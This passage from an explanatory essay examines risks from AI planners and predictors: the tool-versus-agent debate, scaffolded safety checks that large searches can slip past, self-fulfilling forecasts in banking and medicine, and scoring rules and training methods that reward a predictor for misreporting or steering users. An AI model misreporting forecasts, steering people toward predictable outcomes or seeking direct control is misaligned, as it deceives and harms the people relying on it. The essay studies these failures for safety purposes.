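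*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents this remedy as straightforward, but one reader commented that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The exact posterior that LawZero wants to approximate already combines prior beliefs with data, so if its prior were sound, plans ranked by it would not turn out worse than predicted on average. But the network that LawZero would actually run only approximates this posterior, and a search over its answers will favour plans whose results it overestimates.

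The two failures can combine. The breach scored 0.97 and the pumps 0.90. If each figure carries an independent error of 0.05, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 between two equally good plans, so the council might flood the village and gain nothing by it.

### The case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that such planners could be safe if they only made suggestions. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for ignoring the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". This part of his critique appeared separately on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

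Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as both starting by calculating, from existing data, which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the two steps, so they can always write "summarise" instead of "execute".

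Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle that has goals and is locked in a box. He thought it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to trick its users. He also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run this way. A powerful tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent.

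Whether a tool's search can favor deception depends on what the tool scores. A route planner normally scores what would happen if someone drove a given route. It doesn't compare messages, so displaying a false one can't improve a route's score. A slightly different program would score what would happen if it displayed a given screen. A warning about an imaginary crash might then score highest, because it would get more drivers off a slow road. This program selects its outputs for their effects, so it is an agent even though it doesn't drive the car. A comment under Karnofsky's text points out that his "prediction function" could be read either way. His argument works only if the function is like the normal route planner.

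### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later. He granted that such a tool might turn out to be the right design, but denied that it was obviously safe or that it would avoid the hard technical work. He thought a description like "it just shows you plans" sounds simple because it leaves the difficult parts unspecified. The program has to work out what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict the effects of each action, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result.

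A program can't go through every possible plan for a problem such as curing a disease, so it has to take shortcuts, and the plan it returns depends on those shortcuts as well as on the score. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, but it took about 30 years of mathematics and computing to show that 20 moves are enough for every position.

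The explanation worried him more. A chess computer chooses a move by searching a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as promised. A designer could add a score for good explanations, but would then have to define a good one. If the score rewards accurate beliefs in users, it also favors situations that are easy to describe. If it rewards good outcomes, a false explanation that leads people to the right action will score higher than a true one that doesn't. Either way, the program now scores its own messages by their effect on the reader, which brings back the problem of the imaginary crash.

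Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software is naturally a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than any person could approve them, but people tend to notice the programs that require their approval.

His reply weakens the reassurance Karnofsky found in the user's freedom to refuse. That freedom is very useful when the user can judge the plan, as drivers can in a city they know, or as a mathematician can by checking a proof, however it was found. It is much less useful for the protein, where the user has to trust the answer or do without it. But the reply does not show that a tool must deceive anyone. A designer can avoid the problem with explanations by scoring only the actions and then printing the raw calculation, though the output may be unreadable.

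### Competition between tools and agents

The essayist Gwern raises a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He accepts that tools would be safer but predicts that people won't stick to them. "Want" is a figure of speech here, since the pressure he describes comes from users and markets.

His first argument is economic. Once the machine's part of a job is fast, the person who approves each step becomes the bottleneck. If approvals take half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, and a competitor who drops the approvals can go much faster. The person also doesn't always add safety. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer team up, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and Gwern reports that from around 2007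 the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives data. He adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting does not help, which takes data and time. It also doesn't show how large the advantage is.

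A planner may even recommend that it be given direct control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal, the tool is one of the resources that person has. If "let the system run this directly" is on the list of actions and has the highest chance of success, the planner will recommend it, even without any desire for control.

Karnofsky had anticipated the race for power. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an unsafe agent would not apply a theory of safe agents either, so the sensible response is to prevent people from releasing unsafe agents. That may be good advice, but in giving it he concedes that the tool design gives no protection against people who decline to use it.

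Gwern's economic argument has held up well as a forecast of what companies would sell, and Karnofsky's expectation has not. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio described AI as moving from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. The gym customer was using such an agent for an everyday errand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the same commercial reason as Gwern for building agents, which is that users want them. It also claims that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their makers intend.

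The claim that agents are also more intelligent is harder to judge from current practice. Today's agents first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and companies then train them further by trial and error on tasks. The second stage has clearly made them better at getting things done, but much of what they know comes from the first, which is the kind of passive prediction that Gwern expected to fall behind. Many people also still use software as a tool. They ask a question, read the answer and decide for themselves, or they get directions from a route planner and do the driving. But the hope that the most capable systems would work this way by default has failed.

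### Putting the agency in readable code

LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, accepts that most customers don't want a predictor without goals. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said that the world is "demanding and building" agents that have goals. He proposes supplying the goals from outside the predictor. A program can query an honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, repeat the query for other actions, and choose an action based on the results. This is the loop from the start of the section with a safety condition added.

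Bengio and colleagues care where the loop runs, and they place it in a *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor that selects the questions and determines how the answers are used. They require every choice made outside the predictor to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. For example, the scaffold may choose the option with the lower predicted harm, but nobody may train that preference into the predictor.

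Lu and Bengio describe how this could work for a software repair. The scaffold proposes installing a patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service, or open a new security hole. The scaffold compares these estimates with limits set in advance, then installs the patch, requests more checks or human approval, or falls back on a safer option.

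The council's U would be a few lines of text, so anyone who read it could see that it left out the village, and the council could add the village without retraining anything. This is a real advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in the weights of a network. If the predictor is honest, it will also estimate a plan's harm without understating it to favor the plan, which one can't assume of an agent that grades its own proposals.

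Still, reading a goal is much easier than foreseeing which plan will satisfy it. The instruction to keep the town dry looks harmless, and its flaw shows only when the search finds the breach. The designers also have to define the harm that the scaffold should avoid, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and leave open.

A larger search also makes it more likely that a dangerous plan will get past the safety check. Suppose the check wrongly clears one dangerous plan in every hundred, and the search finds a hundred dangerous plans. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If dangerous plans also tend to score well on the user's goal, as the breach did, the scaffold will then choose one of those that got through. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to estimates of harm, and it requires no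 ill will in the predictor. The obvious defences are stricter limits, fewer candidates and human review of unusual plans, but each reduces the speed or power that made people want an agent.

Bengio and colleagues set the limit for each answer conservatively to allow for errors, and separately limit the risk that builds up over a whole deployment. Their published guarantee covers the predictor but not the safety of agents that people build on it. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can extend to an agent if developers modify the training.

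The scaffold also needs a safe default. A predictor that only answers questions defaults to withholding the answer, which the published analysis assumes is the cautious choice. An agent in charge of the town's pumps doesn't have that option. If its check rejects every plan on Thursday night, the river will keep rising, so someone must decide beforehand what the pumps will do in that case.

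## How accurate forecasts do harm through the people who act on them

A forecast can do harm even when everyone who uses it means well and no program is searching for plans. People change their behaviour when they hear a forecast, and the change may leave them or others worse off.

The best-known example is the sociologist Merton's (1948) parable, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, of a bank run in 1932. One Wednesday, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is solvent and well run, cannot pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and believe the rumour, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed, since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it began, but the depositors made it true by believing it. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not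 affect its orbit.

Merton's main example of a self-fulfilling prophecy came from American trade unions. Many white unionists excluded Black workers from their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few jobs except those employers offered during strikes, so the unionists kept seeing what they expected. Merton reports that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers.

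Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause. The depositors think they foresaw the trouble, when their own withdrawals caused it. This makes real cases hard to identify, because banks also fail when they really are insolvent, and a depositor can't easily tell the difference. The best evidence comes from experiments that manipulate beliefs. One operation for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, seemed to relieve pain impressively, but surgeons then tried sham operations and found that the real one had no physical effect.

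Merton's rumour was false at first, but an accurate forecast could have ruined the bank too. Suppose a trusted forecaster with an excellent record announces a 98 percent chance that the bank will fail this week. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The forecast was accurate if the forecaster allowed for the rush. A forecast of 2 percent might have been just as accurate, because it would have kept the depositors calm.

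### Forecasts that stay correct after people hear them

Let the *reaction function* f(p) be the probability of an event after someone publicly forecasts it with probability p. If f(p) varies with p, the forecast is a *performative prediction*, meaning that announcing it changes the event's probability. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct once announced.

Acting on a forecast can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the extra cost then causes the default. It also describes hospitals that give extra help to patients who are predicted to need readmission soon, which can keep them out of hospital. People may also game a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions borrowers who adjust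 their finances to suit a credit model until it no longer works.

Suppose the bank's depositors stay calm if the forecast probability of failure is 0.2 or less, and the actual probability is then 0.02. A forecast of 0.8 or more causes a full run, and the actual probability is 0.98. Between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, the actual probability rises linearly.

| Announced probability of failure | Resulting probability of failure |
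|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 |

The forecaster can announce 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 and be correct each time. A predictor without preferences has no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank. It has no reason to choose the one that destroys it either, so the bank's fate may depend on something as arbitrary as the number from which the software starts its calculation. (A predictor that chose among fixed points for the sake of its own score would no longer be indifferent to what happens.)

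The first forecast matters because forecasters often correct themselves step by step. A forecast of 0.51 produces a 0.516 chance of failure. Announcing 0.516 raises the chance to about 0.526, and the corrections continue upward until they reach 0.98. If the first forecast is 0.49, they lead down to 0.02. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains a general theorem that, under certain technical conditions, a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced settles on a single stable version if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The depositors respond too strongly to meet that condition, since in the middle range each extra 0.01 in the forecast adds 0.016 to the chance of failure.

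### Whether a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, answered him with a mathematical argument. They argued that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome varies continuously, without jumps, as the published forecast changes.

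Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the simplest version of the proof. Since f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p, and that forecast is correct. The difference can cross 0 more than once, as it does for the bank.

The river town has only one fixed point. Suppose that a more alarming forecast brings out more volunteers to fill sandbags, and that the chance of a flood is 0.7 with no volunteers and 0.4 with a full turnout. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the chance of a flood becomes f(p) = 0.7 − 0.3p. Announcing 0.7 brings out enough people to lower the chance to 0.49, which makes the forecast look alarmist. The correct forecast is about 0.54, because the chance of a flood is still about 0.54 after people respond to it.

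There may be no correct forecast if the council's response doesn't change continuously with the forecast. For example, if the council calls out all the volunteers when the forecast is at least 0.5 and none otherwise, a forecast below 0.5 leads to a 0.7 chance of a flood, and a forecast of 0.5 or more leads to a 0.4 chance, so no forecast is correct.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. In the town, the software could announce slightly less than 0.5 a third of the time and slightly more than 0.5 the rest of the time. Floods would then come half the time, matching the average forecast, but they would come on 70 percent of the days with the lower forecast. Perdomo's method can pass much stricter tests than matching the average, and it can learn from observed outcomes without knowing f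 in advance.

Before this, knowing that a correct forecast existed often did little to help forecasters find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In richer models, it is also less certain that a correct forecast exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

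None of these results shows that a correct forecast is a good one. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and yet explain none of the variation in them. The bank's middle fixed point shows how this can happen. A forecaster who announces 0.5 is correct, but the announcement makes the bank's future as uncertain as possible, whereas either of the other correct forecasts would have made it almost certain.

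In the flood example, the correct forecast of 0.54 also leaves the town at higher risk than a false one would. If the software announced that a flood was certain, everyone would come out with sandbags and the chance would fall to 0.4. A predictor without preferences won't tell this lie, which is an advantage over time, because the volunteers would soon stop believing a forecaster that always announced disaster. But anyone who learns how people react to forecasts can use that knowledge to steer them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that takes its own possible announcements into account when it predicts outcomes. The researchers steered events toward a different result by changing only the rule for choosing what to announce.

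### A medical model whose accuracy improves as patients die

Doctors use models that predict patients' outcomes to help decide whom to treat. The usual argument for adopting one is that it predicted well in a validation study. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that predicting well in validation is not enough to justify adopting a model, and that a harmful model can continue to look accurate after doctors start using it.

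Their main example is hypothetical. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer patients, and it decides to keep the therapy for those it expects to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited and continued it for those who didn't.

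An invented example illustrates the effect on the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With treatment, 80 percent of the slow group and 55 percent of the fast group would survive six months. The centre treats only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 60 percent, so the fast group goes untreated and its survival falls to 35 percent.

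| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow group | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors, fast group | 55 | 35 |
| Total deaths | 65 | 85 |
| AUC of the model | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two kinds of patient. Here it is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

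While the centre treats everyone, there are 135 × 65 = 8,775 such pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, which happens in 80 × 45 = 3,600 pairs. In another 80 × 20 + 55 × 45 = 4,075 pairs, the forecasts tie because both patients had the same kind of tumour. The AUC is (3,600 + 4,075/2) / 8,775, or 0.64. The same calculation after the change gives 0.73. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly because twenty more patients have died, all from the group with the worse forecast.

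Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if using it gives some group of patients worse outcomes than before, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Their main theorem states that some models are both, in a simple setting with two groups of patients. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same.

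If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the model will be self-fulfilling, however well it predicted before. Suppose a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital restricts it to patients with good forecasts. The patients who lose it will do worse, and the model's AUC will rise.

A change in the AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the model predicts and what doctors did before.

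| Who gets treatment under the model | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
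| Patients likely to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes a common kind of success, in which a model picks out people at high risk of a heart attack, doctors give them a drug that works, and their risk falls closer to everyone else's. The groups' outcomes now differ less, so the model's AUC drops. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

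Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for about 4,600 combinations of treatment effect, group size and past policy to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models need extreme conditions. Such models arose even when treatment effects were moderate, and when the effects differed little between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

### Why calibration doesn't solve the problem

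Researchers also judge models by their *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the patients it gives a 70 percent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. If using it had changed a group's outcomes, its old forecasts for that group would now be wrong.

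In the numerical example, a calibration check would reveal the harm. The model predicts 55 percent survival for the fast group, and only 35 percent survive. But according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers check calibration much less often than measures like the AUC, and the usual response to a model that has drifted is to update it. An updated model would predict 35 percent. The centre would still withhold treatment and 35 percent would survive, so the model would be calibrated again and would have reached a fixed point. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.194, slightly lower than the 0.204 when the centre treated everyone, because the deaths would be easier to predict.

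With a different treatment threshold, an accurate forecast could lead the centre to either policy. If the centre treats only patients with a forecast above 50 percent, then a forecast of 55 percent gets the fast group treated, and 55 percent survive. A forecast of 35 percent stops their treatment, and 35 percent survive. Both forecasts are correct, but 20 more patients in every 100 die after the second.

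The model's basic fault is that it predicts how long patients live under the old policy, when the centre needs to know how much longer they will live because of radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. If slow-growing tumours don't respond to radiotherapy, such a model would predict 80 percent survival for the slow group with or without it, and for the fast group 55 percent with it and 35 percent without. The centre could then treat only the fast group. As many patients would survive as when it treated everyone, and 100 would be spared the side effects. To learn whether a model helps in practice, the researchers would give it to some randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

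The mathematics is sound but covers only a narrow setting. The study used no patient data and doesn't show how many hospitals have made this mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues name a real tool with a similar purpose, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They don't measure whether using it has caused any deaths.

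### Records that depend on earlier forecasts

A forecast can also corrupt the data used for later forecasts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses a hypothetical model used to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent don't get it. Suppose this rules out people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer get a treatment that could have saved them. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't give ECMO to these patients.

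Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died even with it. Even the second kind makes it harder to learn from past cases, because the records look the same whether or not treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a poor forecast. This approach leaves less data to learn from and works only while some doctors still ignore the forecast.

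In policing, the records can become misleading even if the amount of crime doesn't change. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each patrol records an average of four offences a month in either district. With five patrols in each district, the police expect 20 records from each, but by chance they get 22 and 18. Software trained on these records forecasts more crime in the first district, so the police send eight patrols there and two to the other. The next month they record 32 offences in the first district and 8 in the second. The records now seem to support the forecast much more strongly, which gives the police a reason to keep the patrols where they are. People in the first district are then four times as likely as people in the second to get caught for the same behaviour.

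The software's forecast of 32 and 8 would be exactly right for recorded crime but badly wrong for actual crime. The police could correct the error by dividing each district's recorded crimes by its number of patrols, which gives four per patrol in both districts, or by using data that don't depend on patrols, such as surveys of victims. Real corrections are harder, because patrols may also deter crime or change how willing people are to report it. A predictor without preferences would not resist these corrections, but it also would not detect the error if its only task was to predict the records.

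### Forecasts that destroy insurance

An accurate forecast can make people worse off even if it changes neither the event nor the records. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971. It happens because people can insure one another only while they don't know who will suffer the loss.

Two farmers know that a storm will destroy one farmer's entire crop, but they don't know whose. The other will keep a crop worth 100. Suppose each farmer's utility is the square root of his wealth, so that going from 0 to 50 matters more to him than going from 50 to 100. If they don't agree to share, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5. If they agree to share whatever survives, each is sure to end up with 50, which has a utility of 7.07, so both want to sign the agreement.

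Now suppose a public forecast reveals, before they sign, whose crop the storm will destroy. The farmer whose crop is safe no longer has a reason to share it, so one farmer ends up with 100 and the other with nothing. Before the forecast is published, each farmer's expected utility from its release is only 5, so both would vote to keep it secret. The storm destroys the same crop either way, and the surviving crop is still worth 100. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each farmer's choice depends on what the other knows.

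The loss grows as the forecast becomes more accurate. Suppose it correctly identifies the safe farm with probability r. The farmer it favours can expect a utility of 10r on his own, so he accepts an equal share as long as r is no more than about 0.71. Above that, his neighbour can still persuade him to share by offering him more than half. When r is 0.8, 64 of the 100 is just enough, which gives the two farmers utilities of 8 and 6, or 7 on average. When the forecast is certain, only the full 100 would be enough, so the farmers make no agreement and the average falls to 5.

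The forecast does no harm if it comes after both farmers have signed, because each still gets 50. A forecast that comes before they sign can still be worth having if it gives the farmer in the storm's path time to harvest early. If that farmer can save a crop worth more than about 17, each farmer's expected utility is higher with the forecast and no agreement than with the agreement and no forecast.

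## How scoring a predictor can give it a stake in what happens

When people react to a forecast, its score depends both on how well it matches what happens next and on how predictable their reaction makes the event. Training or selecting a predictor for its score can therefore reward it for steering events toward predictable outcomes as well as for forecasting accurately.

Suppose the depositors at a bank stay calm while the forecast chance of failure is below 0.6, and the bank then fails with probability 0.30. A forecast of 0.6 or more starts a run, which raises the probability to 0.95. The forecasts 0.30 and 0.95 are both fixed points, still correct once announced. The expected Brier penalty of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p):

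- announcing 0.30: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21
- announcing 0.95: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

A predictor that chooses the report with the lowest expected penalty will announce 0.95 and ruin the bank, even though its forecast is honest. The logarithmic score leads to the same choice, with a penalty of about 0.20 for announcing 0.95 and 0.61 for the other report.

The scoring rule favors the prediction closer to certainty, whether or not the bank fails. If the fixed points were 0.05 and 0.70, the same predictor would save the bank, because 0.05 is closer to 0 than 0.70 is to 1. The predictor therefore ranks outcomes by how predictable they are, and because that ranking affects its output, it has a preference that nobody intended. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats the bleakest version of this worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". A predictor would need enormous influence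 to cause deaths for this reason, and its training would have to reward using that influence.

### When the best-scoring report is false

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is at least correct, but often the best-scoring forecast is wrong. Suppose a second bank has steadier depositors, and a forecast of p leads to a probability of failure of f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p. The only fixed point is 0.375, since 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.375. The expected penalty is f(1 − f) for the uncertainty that remains, plus (p − f)² for misreporting. The total is 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p², which is lowest when p is one third rather than 0.375.

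| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2344 | 0 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.2322 | 0.0011 | 0.2333 |
| 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.2340 |

The best-scoring report understates the chance that the bank will fail. This reassures depositors a little, which makes failure less likely and the outcome easier to predict. Near the honest report, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to the error. A small enough lie therefore improves the score, unless the forecast has no influence or the honest answer is exactly 0.5.

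In the river town, where alarming forecasts bring out volunteers with sandbags, the best-scoring forecast is also lower than the honest one, but for a worse reason. With the earlier reaction function of 0.7 − 0.3p, the honest forecast is about 0.538 and the best-scoring one is about 0.531. The lower forecast keeps a few volunteers at home, which makes a flood slightly more likely and therefore slightly easier to forecast.

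These errors are small because the reactions are weak. If the second bank's depositors reacted three times as strongly, with f(p) = 0.15 + 0.6p, the honest forecast would still be 0.375, but the best-scoring report would be 0. The predictor would then be calling failure impossible when its true chance was 0.15. Its expected penalty would be 0.15, compared with 0.234 for the honest forecast.

### How large the errors can be

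In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered an expert, human or machine, who knows how people will react and picks the report with the best expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found reaction functions with only one fixed point, meaning a report that is accurate once people have reacted to it, where some other report scores better. This can happen even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence. They also proved that if the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring report short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed point.

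They then showed that for a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, the error, meaning the gap between the report and the resulting probability, is at most the slope of the reaction function times the report's distance from 0.5. For the steadier bank, this is 0.2 × 0.167, or 0.033, which is exactly the error in the table. A report is always within 0.5 of 0.5, so the error can never exceed half the slope. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5.

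A different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there are only two possible outcomes and people's reactions have a known maximum strength. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty for a given misstatement grows exponentially with the reported probability. To keep the error below 0.01 at the steadier bank, the penalty has to be about 28 times as large near two thirds as near one half. With a slope of 0.5, it has to be about 4,000 times as large. A model trained under such a rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with comparable accuracy has the drawback of such uneven penalties.

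These rules also still favour some fixed points over others. In the example of the bank with two fixed points, a rule whose stakes rise with the forecast selects 0.95, and its mirror image selects 0.30. Choosing the mirror image would require the designer to decide that the bank should survive, the kind of value judgement that people hoped to avoid by building a pure predictor.

Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given maximum strength. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence on the outcome.

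A simulation tested how large errors typically are, using 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. Of these runs, 948 finished within the time limit. The error, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The best-scoring report was on average 0.15 away from the fixed point. Nobody knows whether real audiences resemble random matrices, so these figures show only that large errors can occur without a contrived example.

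All these results concern a predictor that considers its own influence when it chooses a report. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered procedures that repeatedly treat the outcome as given and fit the forecast to it, like the step-by-step corrections that took the Last National Bank's forecast to 0.02 or 0.98. At the steadier bank, such corrections lead to the honest forecast of 0.375, regardless of the starting point or the score.

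Both kinds of procedure can look like plain training for accuracy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes its field as the search for algorithms whose models do well on the data the models themselves bring about. A model can do this by learning more about how people behave or by making their behavior easier to predict.

### Selection can reward steering that nobody planned

A predictor can benefit from its own influence without working out that it has any. Suppose daily demand for bread at a shop is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 loaves, and the grocer orders the number that forecasting software predicts will sell. One program always predicts 100 and is wrong on a third of days, when the shop sells only 80. Another always predicts 80 and is always right, because the shop has only 80 loaves to sell. A grocer who judges the programs by their accuracy will keep the second, even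 though the shop then turns customers away on most days. Neither program plans anything, but choosing by accuracy favours the one that makes sales predictable.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training gives a learner a stake in what happens. They distinguish an incentive that is merely present, because some behaviour would improve the score, from one that is revealed to the learner, because training can select that behaviour. Ordinary training often hides an incentive to change the world, since each update depends only on the current error.

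The first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. The learner can cheat by predicting more than 0.5 for the second number, which stops the first number from varying in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next round easier. In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, but the training counts only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should never cooperate.

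Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often failed, because learners that had given up some performance early to make their later tasks easier were doing well when survivors were chosen.

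The same failure can occur without this kind of selection. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, was run without a population and still failed in three of five runs and cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It had picked up a correlation between cooperating and receiving the benefits of cooperation, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in an easier future, the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced cheating to nearly normal levels in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

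The remedy of moving learners between copies failed in a more realistic simulation of a news service that predicts which articles people will click. Showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate.

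Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so their results are not evidence that real news services change their readers in this way. The experiments do show that changing how developers select models can favor models that steer users, even if the definition of accuracy stays the same.

### The Predict-O-Matic and a fixed record

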